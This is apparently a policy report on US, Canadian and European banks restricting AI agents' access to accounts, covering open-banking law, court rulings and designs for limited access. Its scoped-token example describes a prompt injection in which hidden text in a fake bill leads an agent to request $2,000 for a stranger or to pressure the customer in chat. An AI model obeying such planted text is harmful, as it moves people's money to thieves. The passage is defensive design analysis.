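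Other evidence could help show whether the banks were also protecting their deposits. Banks could publish how much customers have lost to agents' mistakes compared with ordinary fraud. Internal memos might show whether the people who decided on the block were discussing stolen passwords or interest costs. If banks that pay high rates, and so stand to gain deposits from agents, refused password logins as firmly as JPMorgan does, that would suggest a motive other than protecting deposits. First Internet Bank, an online bank, built a read-only connection for AI models, which suggests that even a bank with less to fear from rate shopping may prefer to keep passwords away from agents.

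Security and the wish to keep cheap deposits probably both influenced the banks, but in different decisions. The danger of shared passwords is the better explanation for the October blocks. Keeping deposits may matter more when the banks decide whether an agent with safe, limited access can move a customer's savings to a competitor.

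## Do customers have a legal right to let an agent in?

US law gives customers a right to send their account data to another company, but a federal court has stopped the government from enforcing the rule that would implement it. Customers have no general right to make a bank carry out payments for an outside agent, and no federal law requires a bank to accept a login from software. A Chase customer who objects to the October block would therefore have little to sue over, unless JPMorgan also closed its approved data connections.

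### What Section 1033 promises

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give consumers information about their accounts on request, subject to rules from the CFPB. An older privacy law let banks share data when a customer told them to, but didn't require it.

The CFPB finished its rule in October 2024. It covers banks with at least $850 million in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). These banks must share 24 months of transactions, the terms of the account and some personal details with any company the customer authorizes, and they can't charge for it. The company may use the data only as reasonably needed to provide the service the customer requested, and it must ask for permission again after a year.

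The 2024 rule would suit a customer who wants Muse to watch a checking account, because the bank could refuse Meta access only for reasonable security concerns. But Meta would have to use a data connection built for outside companies, and the rule forbids banks from letting those companies log in to it with the customer's username and password. Even if the rule had been in full force in October, the banks could still have blocked password logins.

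The rule also does little to help agents make payments. Banks must share the account and routing numbers, or a substitute for them, which another company can use to collect money from the account. An electricity company could collect a $140 bill this way. But the rule doesn't require the bank to send the $140 when an agent tells it to.

JPMorgan and the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, objected even to this limited help with payments. They said customers would make more payments straight from their accounts, which may carry weaker protections than card payments. The Congressional Research Service points out that card payments also earn the banks fees.

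### Could an AI agent be a customer's representative?

Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) explains that Section 1033 lets consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives" request data. In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for somebody else, and Congress wasn't thinking of software when it wrote the section in 2010, so the word "agents" doesn't settle whether the section covers Muse.

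Meta can be a representative, but Muse itself probably can't. Under the 2024 rule, a company qualifies by telling the customer what data it wants, getting the customer's consent and promising to follow the rule's limits. It qualifies whether it reads the data with an AI model or an ordinary budgeting program.

In August 2025 the CFPB reopened the question by asking the public whether to limit "representative" to fiduciaries, according to the National Law Review. A fiduciary has a legal duty to put the customer's interests ahead of its own. Meta would find it difficult to meet that standard because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives it a reason to favor businesses that pay.

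Banks pushed for the fiduciary requirement, but Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that people in the industry think the CFPB probably won't adopt it. If they are right, makers of personal agents will still be able to request data. The requirement would also keep out many budgeting apps, so it is a very broad response to concerns about untrustworthy companies.

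### Why nobody can enforce the rule yet

The Bank Policy Institute, a Kentucky bank and the state's bankers' association sued on the day the CFPB finished the rule, arguing that the rule went beyond what Congress had authorized. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB agreed that its own rule was unlawful. Two months later it decided to rewrite the rule instead of abandoning it, and the court put the lawsuit on hold.

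The court also barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule in the meantime, according to Bloom Credit, a financial data company. The largest banks were due to start complying on April 1, 2026, but the deadline had no legal effect. Customers can't easily enforce Section 1033 themselves either, because courts have generally not let individuals sue under this part of Dodd-Frank.

Reports in December 2025 suggested that the CFPB might issue a new rule immediately, without the usual public comment period. It later seemed to return to the normal procedure, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*. The normal procedure is slower, but it gives opponents one less reason to challenge the rule in court.

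In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) said that such reviews normally take no more than 90 days and that this one might take only weeks. But the proposal was still under review in October, and no published text was known by early December. After it is published, the public can comment and the CFPB must write a final version, so customers are unlikely to have an enforceable rule until well into 2027.

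New York could act sooner. Two bills introduced there in March 2026 would create a state version of Section 1033 and require financial institutions to build a data connection for outside companies, but both were still in committee in June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026).

For now, whether customers can let an agent in depends on agreements between companies. JPMorgan lets a Chase customer share a balance with Muse because it has chosen to work with data companies such as Plaid. A bank that ended this access would break its contracts and perhaps the spirit of Section 1033, but the CFPB couldn't use the 2024 rule to stop it.

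### What does the approved route cost?

The hardest argument over the new rule is whether banks can charge for access to customer data. Banks say they should be able to recover the cost of running secure data connections. Financial technology companies say that Section 1033 entitles customers to the data and that a charge would hold back competition. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either side to sue, depending on what the CFPB decides about fees.

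JPMorgan ended its dispute with Plaid in September 2025, without waiting for the decision, through an agreement that "includes a pricing structure". The two companies kept the prices secret but said the deal wouldn't change what Plaid charged its existing customers. JPMorgan later reached similar deals with other data companies.

The CFPB seems to be moving toward the banks' position. In June 2026 it was considering letting banks charge for requests after a certain number of free ones, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026).

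A limit on free requests would affect agents more than most budgeting apps because an agent may check an account much more often. As an invented example, suppose a bank had to answer 100 requests a month for free and could charge one cent for each additional request. An agent that checked the balance every morning would make about 30 requests a month, all of them free. One that checked every 15 minutes would make 2,880 requests in a 30-day month, and the bank could charge $27.80, which is more than the $20 that Meta charges for Muse's Power plan.

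Fees for using the approved route could encourage agent makers to write less wasteful software, since few customers need their balance checked every 15 minutes. But if the fees are too high, agent makers will be more tempted to use password logins, which cost them nothing. A bank that wants agents to stop using passwords therefore has a good reason to keep those fees low.

Fees can also protect a bank's other business. JPMorgan reportedly planned its highest charges for companies that focus on payments, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this may be meant to discourage payments that compete with cards. Payments carry a greater risk of fraud than balance checks, so a higher charge may be partly justified. But a bank could set the price so high that hardly any outside agent could afford to connect, while its own agent used the same data for free. The final rule will have to define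 what counts as a cost.

### When is it illegal to log in anyway?

A customer who gives Muse a bank password breaks a contract, which isn't normally a crime. It is harder to say whether Meta breaks the law when Muse uses the password.

The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorization. Violations can lead to prosecution or a civil lawsuit. When a user has agreed to the access but the website hasn't, courts most often turn to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission, and it continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Power's access after that notice broke the law, even though the users had permitted it.

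The judges illustrated this with a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out and forbid him to return, because he needs the bank's permission to enter the building as well as his friend's permission to open the box. JPMorgan could similarly argue that Muse needs the bank's permission as well as a customer's password.

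Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity tested whether this reasoning applies to AI agents. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, demanded in writing that Perplexity keep it out, and sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising.

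In March 2026, a federal judge relied on *Power Ventures* and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon while the case continued, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. The Ninth Circuit canceled the order on August 4.

The appeals court focused on which computer connects to Amazon. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The assistant couldn't be the one breaking in either, because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that a ruling for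 Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on September 10. The case is back in the lower court, where Amazon has changed its complaint, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026). No court has yet issued a final judgment.

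### How much does the Perplexity ruling help a bank's customers?

It helps some agent makers much more than others. With Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser, the maker's own machines contact the bank, and Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid this kind of direct connection. The table applies the two cases to the different ways an agent can reach an account, assuming the bank has told the agent's maker in writing to stay out.

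| How the agent reaches the bank | Whose computer contacts the bank | Is the maker likely to break the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|
| Through a browser on the customer's own computer, as Comet does | The customer's | Probably not, if other courts follow the Perplexity ruling |
| Through a browser in the maker's data center, as Muse and ChatGPT do | The maker's | Quite possibly, because the facts are closer to *Power Ventures* |
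| Through an authorized connector | Usually a data company's | No, as long as the bank still allows the connection |

Meta could answer that the customer directs Muse just as a Comet user directs the assistant, and that it shouldn't matter where the browser runs. This is sensible from the customer's point of view, since it would be odd if paying the same bill on the same website were legal from a laptop but illegal from a data center. But the court made the browser's location central to its decision, so Meta can't count on this argument.

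A bank in New York also might not face the same law, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind federal courts there. No large US bank is known to have sued the maker of a personal agent. Blocking the agent is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and it doesn't require the bank to prove anything in court.

The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim without requiring Amazon to let the assistant in. The court left Amazon free to set terms of service for its users and didn't rule on other claims, such as interference with a business or with a company's property. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups supporting Perplexity had argued that a platform shouldn't be able to deny users' choice of agent at will. The ruling was much narrower than that, although Everything-PR writes that the judges adopted this position.

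The ruling may push companies to act against their own customers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a correction of a bad precedent. But Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, asks what happens to the users if Perplexity isn't responsible. Amazon could try to enforce its terms against them. Banks could do this more easily than most websites, because they already have a detailed contract with every customer and can close an account. Some banks changed their terms in the fall, which fits this pattern, although worry about losses explains the changes just as well.

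### What have US regulators and Congress done?

On September 2, 2026, before the banks acted, members of Congress discussed AI agents that move money, along with other new forms of digital finance. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) says the financial system still needs a way to identify who sent an agent and who takes responsibility for it. Congress passed no law on the subject in the next three months and isn't known to have taken formal action in response to the October blocks.

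Federal regulators have said very little in public. The strongest evidence of their view is that they reportedly approved the restrictions in private. Albu takes this from the *Financial Times* and doesn't say which regulators approved. Private approval has no legal force. It makes a regulator less likely to order a bank to reopen its login page to agents, but it doesn't protect the bank if a court later finds that it broke the law.

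The agencies also have different jobs. The Federal Reserve supervises banks' safety, so it has good reason to favor a policy that prevents mistaken transfers and sudden withdrawals. The CFPB is supposed to give customers control of their data. An official could consistently welcome banks blocking password access and still insist that they provide a data connection. It would be more troubling if regulators also let banks refuse approved connections, but no large US bank is known to have asked for that.

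California's inquiry is about who pays for an agent's mistakes. It isn't known to cover whether banks may refuse agents altogether, so even an outcome that favored customers wouldn't give them a right to use one.

### Canada has a law but not yet a working right

Canada calls its version of open banking "consumer-driven banking". Parliament passed a first law in 2024 and put the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada in charge. The federal government moved supervision to the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, in its November 2025 budget, and also drew up a fuller version of the law.

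Under this plan, large banks will have to share a customer's data with any accredited company the customer chooses. The Bank of Canada will decide which companies qualify and keep a public list of them. But Canada was still preparing the system at the end of 2026, so an RBC customer couldn't yet use it to demand a connection for Muse.

The first stage will cover only data. The government aims to let accredited companies start payments by mid-2027, and has linked that later stage to a new national system for instant payments. Canada has missed earlier targets for open banking, including a government advisory committee's target of January 2023, so the new date may slip too.

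The law probably won't force the Canadian banks to reverse their October bans on agents that log in as the customer. Meta would need accreditation, or an accredited partner, to use the new data connections. That access would give Kevin Andrews, the blogger from Newfoundland, much of what he asked for.

### Europe and Britain already let other companies start payments

In the European Union, customers have had a broader right since 2018. If a customer agrees, a company with the required license can read the customer's payment account or start a payment from it. The bank can't charge for the basic service or require a contract. It may refuse a particular company only if it has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the national regulator. Britain kept similar rules when it left the EU.

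A bank in Paris would therefore break the law if it refused every outside company's payment instructions, as JPMorgan does with agents acting for retail customers. But the right belongs to licensed companies and their customers. It doesn't let an unlicensed agent log in with a password, so a European bank could still block Muse if Meta had neither a license nor a licensed partner.

The customer also usually has to confirm an online payment with two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation covers only that amount and payee. An agent could prepare the $140 electricity payment, but the customer would still have to approve it. This is close to what Moynihan wants at Bank of America, and it shows that a bank can require a person to authorize a payment without blocking outside companies from the account.

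Britain goes further for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Its competition authority has required the nine largest banks to support "sweeping", in which the customer sets limits once and a licensed company can then move money without asking each time. The company can, for example, move spare cash from a checking account to a higher-paying savings account at another bank. American banks have no such duty, so each can decide whether an outside agent may move a customer's savings to a competitor.

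## What would controlled access for agents look like?

Under controlled access, a customer lets a named agent do certain things with an account, and the bank enforces those limits. The bank can then accept some of the agent's requests and refuse others, which is hard when the agent logs in with a password. Schwab's trial already works roughly this way for trading.

The website of the Personal Agent Protocol, the standard that Meta is developing with Sierra and others, uses a hotel as an example. The hotel could block all agents or let them do anything a guest can. Between these extremes, it could let any agent search for rooms but require the guest to sign in before an agent sees reservations and to approve any booking. A bank could similarly let any agent read its published savings rates but require a sign-in for balances and an approval for payments. A bank needs stricter controls on payments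 than a hotel needs on bookings, because a customer often can't get a transfer back, while a guest can usually cancel a room.

### What the bank has to check and control

The bank needs to know which agent is making a request. The agent's maker can prove this with a cryptographic signature. It keeps one key secret and publishes a second key that matches it. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the bank uses the public key to check the signature. A program that falsely calls itself ChatGPT can't produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's secret key. ChatGPT's cloud browser already signs its requests.

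American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* argues that identity has to come first because everything else depends on it. A bank does need to tell agents apart to block a bad one without blocking the rest. But a spending limit protects the customer even if the bank is wrong about who sent the request. Akamai, an internet security company, points out that attackers can still misuse an agent with a proven identity, for example to take over accounts.

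The bank also needs proof of what the customer allowed, which a scoped token can provide. This is a revocable digital key that lets its holder take only listed actions, within set limits and for a set time. The bank should enforce those limits on its own computers rather than rely on the agent's software to do it.

For risky steps, such as paying someone new, the bank can ask the customer for approval in its own app, using a message the bank writes itself.

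If something goes wrong, the customer, the bank and the agent's maker need a record they all accept. It should show what the customer allowed, what the agent requested and what the customer approved. FinRegLab (2026), an organization that studies technology in finance, concluded from a symposium on AI that shared industry standards can make disputes easier to resolve.

Finally, the customer should be able to withdraw permission instantly in the bank's app. Doing so stops future payments by the agent but doesn't reverse those already made.

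### Paying a $140 electricity bill with a scoped token

No large US bank seems to offer personal agents a token like this yet, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a customer wants Muse to pay an electricity bill that is usually about $140.

Muse sends the customer to the bank's website to sign in, so it never gets the bank password. There, the customer chooses the electricity company from their existing payees, sets a limit of $200 a month, asks to approve every payment and lets the permission run for a year. The bank then gives Meta a token that carries those limits and works only for requests with Meta's signature.

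When the bill arrives, the payment goes through these steps:

1. Muse reads the bill and sends the bank a signed request to pay the electricity company $140, along with the token.
2. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the customer hasn't withdrawn the token.
3. The bank compares the request with the limits. The payee is correct, and Muse has paid nothing else this month, so $140 is within the $200.
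4. The bank's app shows the amount and the payee on the customer's phone, and the customer approves with a fingerprint.
5. The bank sends the money, records the request and the approval, and tells Muse that the payment went through. Muse can pay the company up to $60 more that month.

Suppose the bill is a fake, and hidden text in it makes Muse ask the bank to send $2,000 to a stranger. The bank refuses at the third step, because the stranger isn't the electricity company and the amount is ten times the limit. The customer never gets an approval request on their phone, so they can't approve the payment by reflex. Splitting the $2,000 into ten payments of $200 wouldn't help the attacker, because each would still go to the wrong payee, and the token doesn't let Muse add payees.

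With a password login, the attacker might have gotten the $2,000. Someone who stole the token from Meta would also need Meta's secret key to use it, and even then could pay only the electricity company.

The refused request is also useful to the bank. An agent that normally pays for electricity but tries to send $2,000 to a stranger has probably been hijacked, so the bank can suspend its token and warn the customer. If hundreds of Muse agents send similar requests on the same afternoon, the bank can suspend every token it has given Meta. This helps address the worry that one trick could work on thousands of agents before the maker fixes it.

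### What the token would miss

If the token names only the electricity company, a hijacked agent could pay a thief's $140 bill from the same company instead of the customer's. The payee and the amount would both look right on the customer's phone. To prevent this, the token would have to include the customer's account number at the company, and the bank would have to check every payment against it.

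The customer could also choose the wrong payee when setting up the token. If the fake bill arrives before setup, the customer may add the scammer to the list of payees and give Muse permission to pay them. The scammer could then collect up to $200 a month, even with the bank enforcing the limit.

Some mistakes come from bad information. Akoya (2026) distinguishes between giving an agent secure access to data and making sure the data is current and complete enough to act on. For example, if the customer has already paid the electricity bill by card but the company's website doesn't show the payment yet, Muse may pay the bill again. The second payment goes to the right company and stays within the limit, so the bank has no reason to refuse it. The customer would be inconvenienced but would probably get a credit on the next bill.

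Limits on separate tokens can also add up. A customer who sets up ten tokens, each with a $200 monthly limit, has let agents spend up to $2,000 a month, perhaps without noticing. A bank could address this with one overall limit for all of a customer's agents.

A low limit can block legitimate payments. If a hot August raises the bill to $230, the bank refuses the payment, and a customer who ignores the message may pay a late fee. Customers who tire of these refusals may set the limit at $1,000, which makes the token more convenient but much less protective.

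The token doesn't protect against two kinds of attack. A hijacked agent that can't send $2,000 could still tell the customer, in a familiar chat window, that the bank needs them to send it. And if the customer has also stored their bank password with Muse, the attacker can use that instead of the token. Controlled access therefore works best when the bank refuses password logins by agents, so the October blocks could be useful alongside tokens.

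### Reading accounts and preparing transfers

Read-only connections are the most developed form of controlled access. Open Banking Tracker's *Banks with MCP Servers* credits Grasshopper Bank as the first US bank to build one with MCP, the standard that Schwab also uses. Since August 2025, Grasshopper's business customers have been able to use an AI model to check their balances and transactions, sort their expenses and forecast their cash flow. Griffin, a British bank, went further with a test version that lets agents open accounts and start payments, but developers were using it in a practice environment without real money.

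Meow, a financial technology company for businesses, lets agents prepare real transfers. According to ai4fis' *An account for every agent*, a customer can connect Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and the agent can then open a checking account, get a card and set up a payment. Someone authorized to approve payments must still release each transfer. Two small banks, Grasshopper and Cross River, hold the money.

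Many businesses already have one employee prepare a payment and another release it, so Meow has fitted the agent into a procedure its customers understand. The procedure may work less well in a household, where one person approves bills between other errands and nobody has the job of checking payments, as someone in an accounts department does.

Lead Bank's *Agentic Commerce* offers companies agents that make payments within limits set on the account and enforced by the bank. The bank also checks each payee against sanctions lists before the money moves. This resembles the scoped token in the electricity example. But the source is a marketing page, and its offer to let agents "transact at scale" seems meant for companies that run many agents, so it doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use Muse this way. Yang's report on smaller banks suggests that more choices for consumers were coming.

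### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood limits the damage an agent can do by keeping it away from most of the customer's money. Robinhood (2026) describes two products it launched on May 27. With Agentic Trading, the customer opens and funds a second investment account, and the agent can trade only with the money in that account. With the Agentic Credit Card, the agent gets its own virtual card number and a spending limit that only the customer can change.

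If a customer has $20,000 at Robinhood and puts $500 into the agent's account, the agent can lose the $500 but not the other $19,500. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. That helps, but Robinhood warns that AI-driven trading can "move quickly" and may be difficult to stop in real time. By the time the customer reads the first notification, the agent may have made several more trades. The $500 limit is the better protection because it doesn't depend on how fast the customer reacts.

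At launch, agents could trade only shares. According to Finder, a website that compares financial products, they can now also place orders for options and cryptocurrency, but they can't transfer cryptocurrency out. That restriction blocks the simplest kind of theft, but an attacker could still buy an obscure asset, trick many agents into buying it too, and sell at a profit once the price rose.

Robinhood seems to have become more cautious about letting agents act without approval. In May, customers could choose whether to approve card purchases, and agents would show them a preview of a trade "when appropriate". On the later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approval for trades is on by default, and many people never change the default.

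Robinhood also promises in the launch announcement that if a transaction looks wrong, its staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. The legal notice at the bottom says that Robinhood doesn't supervise or monitor outside agents, and that the customer assumes all the risk. Both can be true if the staff look only after a complaint. But the customer may have typed the instruction into another company's product, and Robinhood doesn't explain in the announcement how it would obtain the instruction.

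Robinhood has run this system since May, so it could provide some of the best evidence on controlled access. It would help if the company published how much customers have lost to agents' mistakes and how often they have used the kill switch.

### Card networks and signed instructions

Agent Pay, which Mastercard introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to card purchases. The agent gets a token that only it can use instead of the card number, so the shop and the bank that issued the card can see which agent is paying. American Banker reports that Agent Pay is already processing pilot transactions in several countries and that Google's Chrome browser now supports payments by agents.

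These schemes have a head start because card networks already connect banks with shops, replace card numbers with tokens and have rules for disputes. Wallets are being added too. Meta made PayPal a payment option in its Muse assistant two weeks after Muse came out, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026). Card schemes and wallets let agents pay without a bank login, but they don't help with bank transfers.

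A card token identifies the agent, but it doesn't prove what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this with signed instructions. If the customer is present, they use a key on their device to sign the final purchase, including the price. If not, they sign an instruction in advance, such as "buy these shoes if they cost less than $100". The agent sends the signed instruction with the payment, and the companies involved can check that nobody has altered it.

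Signed instructions would be especially valuable in a dispute. If the customer signed an instruction to buy shoes for under $100 and the agent paid $300, everyone could see from the record that the agent overspent. But a signature can't make a vague instruction clear. If the customer signed "send $900 to Alex" and knows two people called Alex, the record would show that the instruction was too vague, but not which Alex the customer meant.

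Every company may build its own version. The AP2 documents warn that an agent might then work only with certain shops or payment methods, and that payment companies would find it harder to spot fraud because they couldn't compare information across agents. Google has an interest in promoting its own standard, but the concern is reasonable. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for one protocol to win, because a single winner is unlikely. Banks may have to support several standards, just as many shops already accept several kinds of card.

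### Meta's protocol and the banks' own talks

Meta and Sierra published a first draft of the Personal Agent Protocol on October 9, four days before JPMorgan announced its block. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from poppy.md, an independent website that tracks the standard, explains that an agent visiting a company first reads a file on the company's website that lists the ways to connect and sign in. The agent can do simple things as a guest, such as checking whether an item is in stock. If the task involves the customer's account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the agent can only read the account or also make changes.

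The draft offers only those two choices so far and lists more detailed limits for later. A customer couldn't use it to tell a bank that an agent may pay only a certain payee, up to $200 a month. Banks could add such limits themselves, since companies decide what agents may do on their systems, but each bank might do it differently. The draft also lets customers sign in with credentials they have already set up with the agent. A bank would presumably require its own login page instead, because otherwise it might be accepting stored passwords again.

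Neely (2026) notes in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that payment extensions could also come later. He approves of the design but expects most customers to accept the recommended settings, which would give whoever chooses them a lot of power. If the recommended setting for a bank account were "write", many people would grant far more access than they need to check a balance.

PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists eight companies as developing the protocol. None is a bank, though one, Rocket, is a mortgage lender. In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) writes that some of the banks that blocked agents are helping to design Meta's official route, and that large banks are negotiating to sell access to agents. The claim about negotiations is plausible, since JPMorgan already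 charges data companies, but no bank had publicly confirmed such a deal by early December.

Bank of America's work with agent makers is the best documented of the large banks' efforts. Albu reports that this work covers liability and how to make sure that customers can trace money an agent has moved. The bank has published neither a draft nor a date for it. Pizzolato (2026) reports in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks had published principles for purchases by agents three weeks before Moynihan spoke about restricting agents, and that payment companies were already going ahead with the technology.

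One fair arrangement would make each party pay for losses from the part it controls. The bank would pay if it let through a payment above the customer's limit. The agent's maker would pay if its agent departed from a clear instruction, and the customer would pay after approving a payment that the bank had described correctly. This would require a shared record like the one signed instructions provide. Agent makers would probably resist, since their terms now leave most of the risk with the customer.

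The known change for Wells Fargo customers after October was to the bank's terms. Beliūnas reports that from November 24, the bank would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own. In November and early December, no large US or Canadian bank that had restricted agents seems to have announced a pilot that lets outside personal agents make payments from a checking account. The table shows how far each design had progressed.

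| Design | What limits the agent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only connections, as at Grasshopper | The agent can't make payments | In use |
| Prepared transfers, as at Meow | A person must release each transfer | In use by businesses |
| Separate account or card, as at Robinhood | The money the customer puts in, or the card's spending limit | In use |
| Card tokens, as in Mastercard Agent Pay | The token works only for one agent and only for card purchases | Pilots in several countries, according to American Banker |
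| Signed instructions, as in AP2 | What the customer signed | Published standard |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Read-only or write access, plus any limits the company adds | Early draft |
| Scoped tokens for payments from a personal checking account | Payee, amount, time and approval | Not known to be on offer at a large US bank |

### How do the options compare?

A bank can choose among a complete ban, read-only access, capped payments to named payees, and full delegation, in which an approved agent can do anything the customer can. JPMorgan's and Citi's October policies banned agents from logging in with passwords but allowed read-only connectors, while BMO's wording was closer to a complete ban.

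| Option | Fraud exposure | Usefulness | Competition | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | None from agents the bank stops, but up to the whole account from any it misses | Almost none | Only the bank's own agent can work with the account | Detecting agents, and helping customers it blocks by mistake |
| Read-only access | No direct transfers, though thieves could use stolen data in scams | Good for budgets, reminders and comparing rates | Outside agents can give advice, but the bank keeps control of payments | Low if the bank already has connectors |
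| Capped payments | Up to the cap until someone notices | Good for regular bills, poor for unusual payments | Outside agents can compete to handle routine payments | High at first, because the bank needs new limits, approvals and dispute procedures |
| Full delegation | As much as the bank lets the customer move | Highest, including moving savings to a better rate | Strongest, if the bank accepts any qualified agent | Potentially the highest, because of disputes over large losses |

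Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers hijack 100 customers' agents in a year, and each customer has $5,000 that could be stolen. With full delegation, the customers could lose a total of $500,000. With a cap of $200 a month, they could lose at most $20,000 if each customer stops the agent within a month. If the token also restricts payments to a named payee, most attackers would get nothing. These limits would reduce losses even if the AI model remained just as easy to trick.

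Capped payments seem the best choice for regular bills, because they offer most of the convenience with a small fraction of the risk. Read-only access is enough for customers who mainly want advice. Full delegation is hard to justify while nobody knows how often agents make mistakes with real payments, but a customer who keeps only $300 in an account might reasonably choose it. Robinhood offers something similar with its separate accounts.

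Even with excellent tokens, a bank could limit competition by giving them only to its own agent and one partner. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, an industry expert named Crone urges banks to bring AI models into their own systems, because "the one who enrolls is the one who controls." He also thinks banks should extend the open banking links they already have with companies like Plaid. This is sound business advice, but banks could use the same control to keep competitors out. Publishing requirements that any agent maker can try to meet would reduce that danger.

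### Should banks ban agents first?

Banks have good reason to block agents from logging in with customers' passwords before the alternative is ready. A mistake or an attack could cost a customer their savings, while most customers lose little by waiting, since few seemed to be using agents in their accounts in October. JPMorgan needed years to move budgeting apps to its own connectors, and accepting every agent with a password for that long would be reckless. A block also pushes agent makers toward the approved route.

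One argument against blocking is that people who want an agent will find a way around it. They might switch to an agent that runs in the browser on their own computer, which is harder for the bank to tell from a person, or to one that doesn't sign its requests. Blocking would then remove the agents that are easiest to identify and leave the others. The Personal Agent Protocol's website says that companies work to detect agents while agents work to avoid detection, and that this is unlikely to last. Meta has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the University of California tests also suggest that blocking works best on agents that identify themselves.

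The history of budgeting apps gives each side some support. Customers shared their passwords with the apps for years although banks disliked it, which suggests that disapproval alone doesn't stop people from using a service they find valuable. But JPMorgan eventually moved apps to its own channel, so a bank can end password sharing if it offers an alternative. The comparison is imperfect because read-only data was enough to chart a customer's spending, but it doesn't let an agent pay bills.

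There is no direct evidence yet on how the October blocks affected password sharing, and Schwab's rough counts of blocked agents don't measure it. A bank could find out more by checking how many of its customers switched to a connector after a block, and by asking a sample of them whether they still gave an agent their password. It could also offer capped payments to only some customers, then compare password sharing and losses between those who got the offer and those who didn't.

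The existing evidence supports blocking password logins more strongly than it supports a long delay in replacing them. Even if a bank is right to refuse Muse's password login, the longer its customers have no other way to let an agent pay a bill, the more reason it has to worry that they will share their passwords without telling it.
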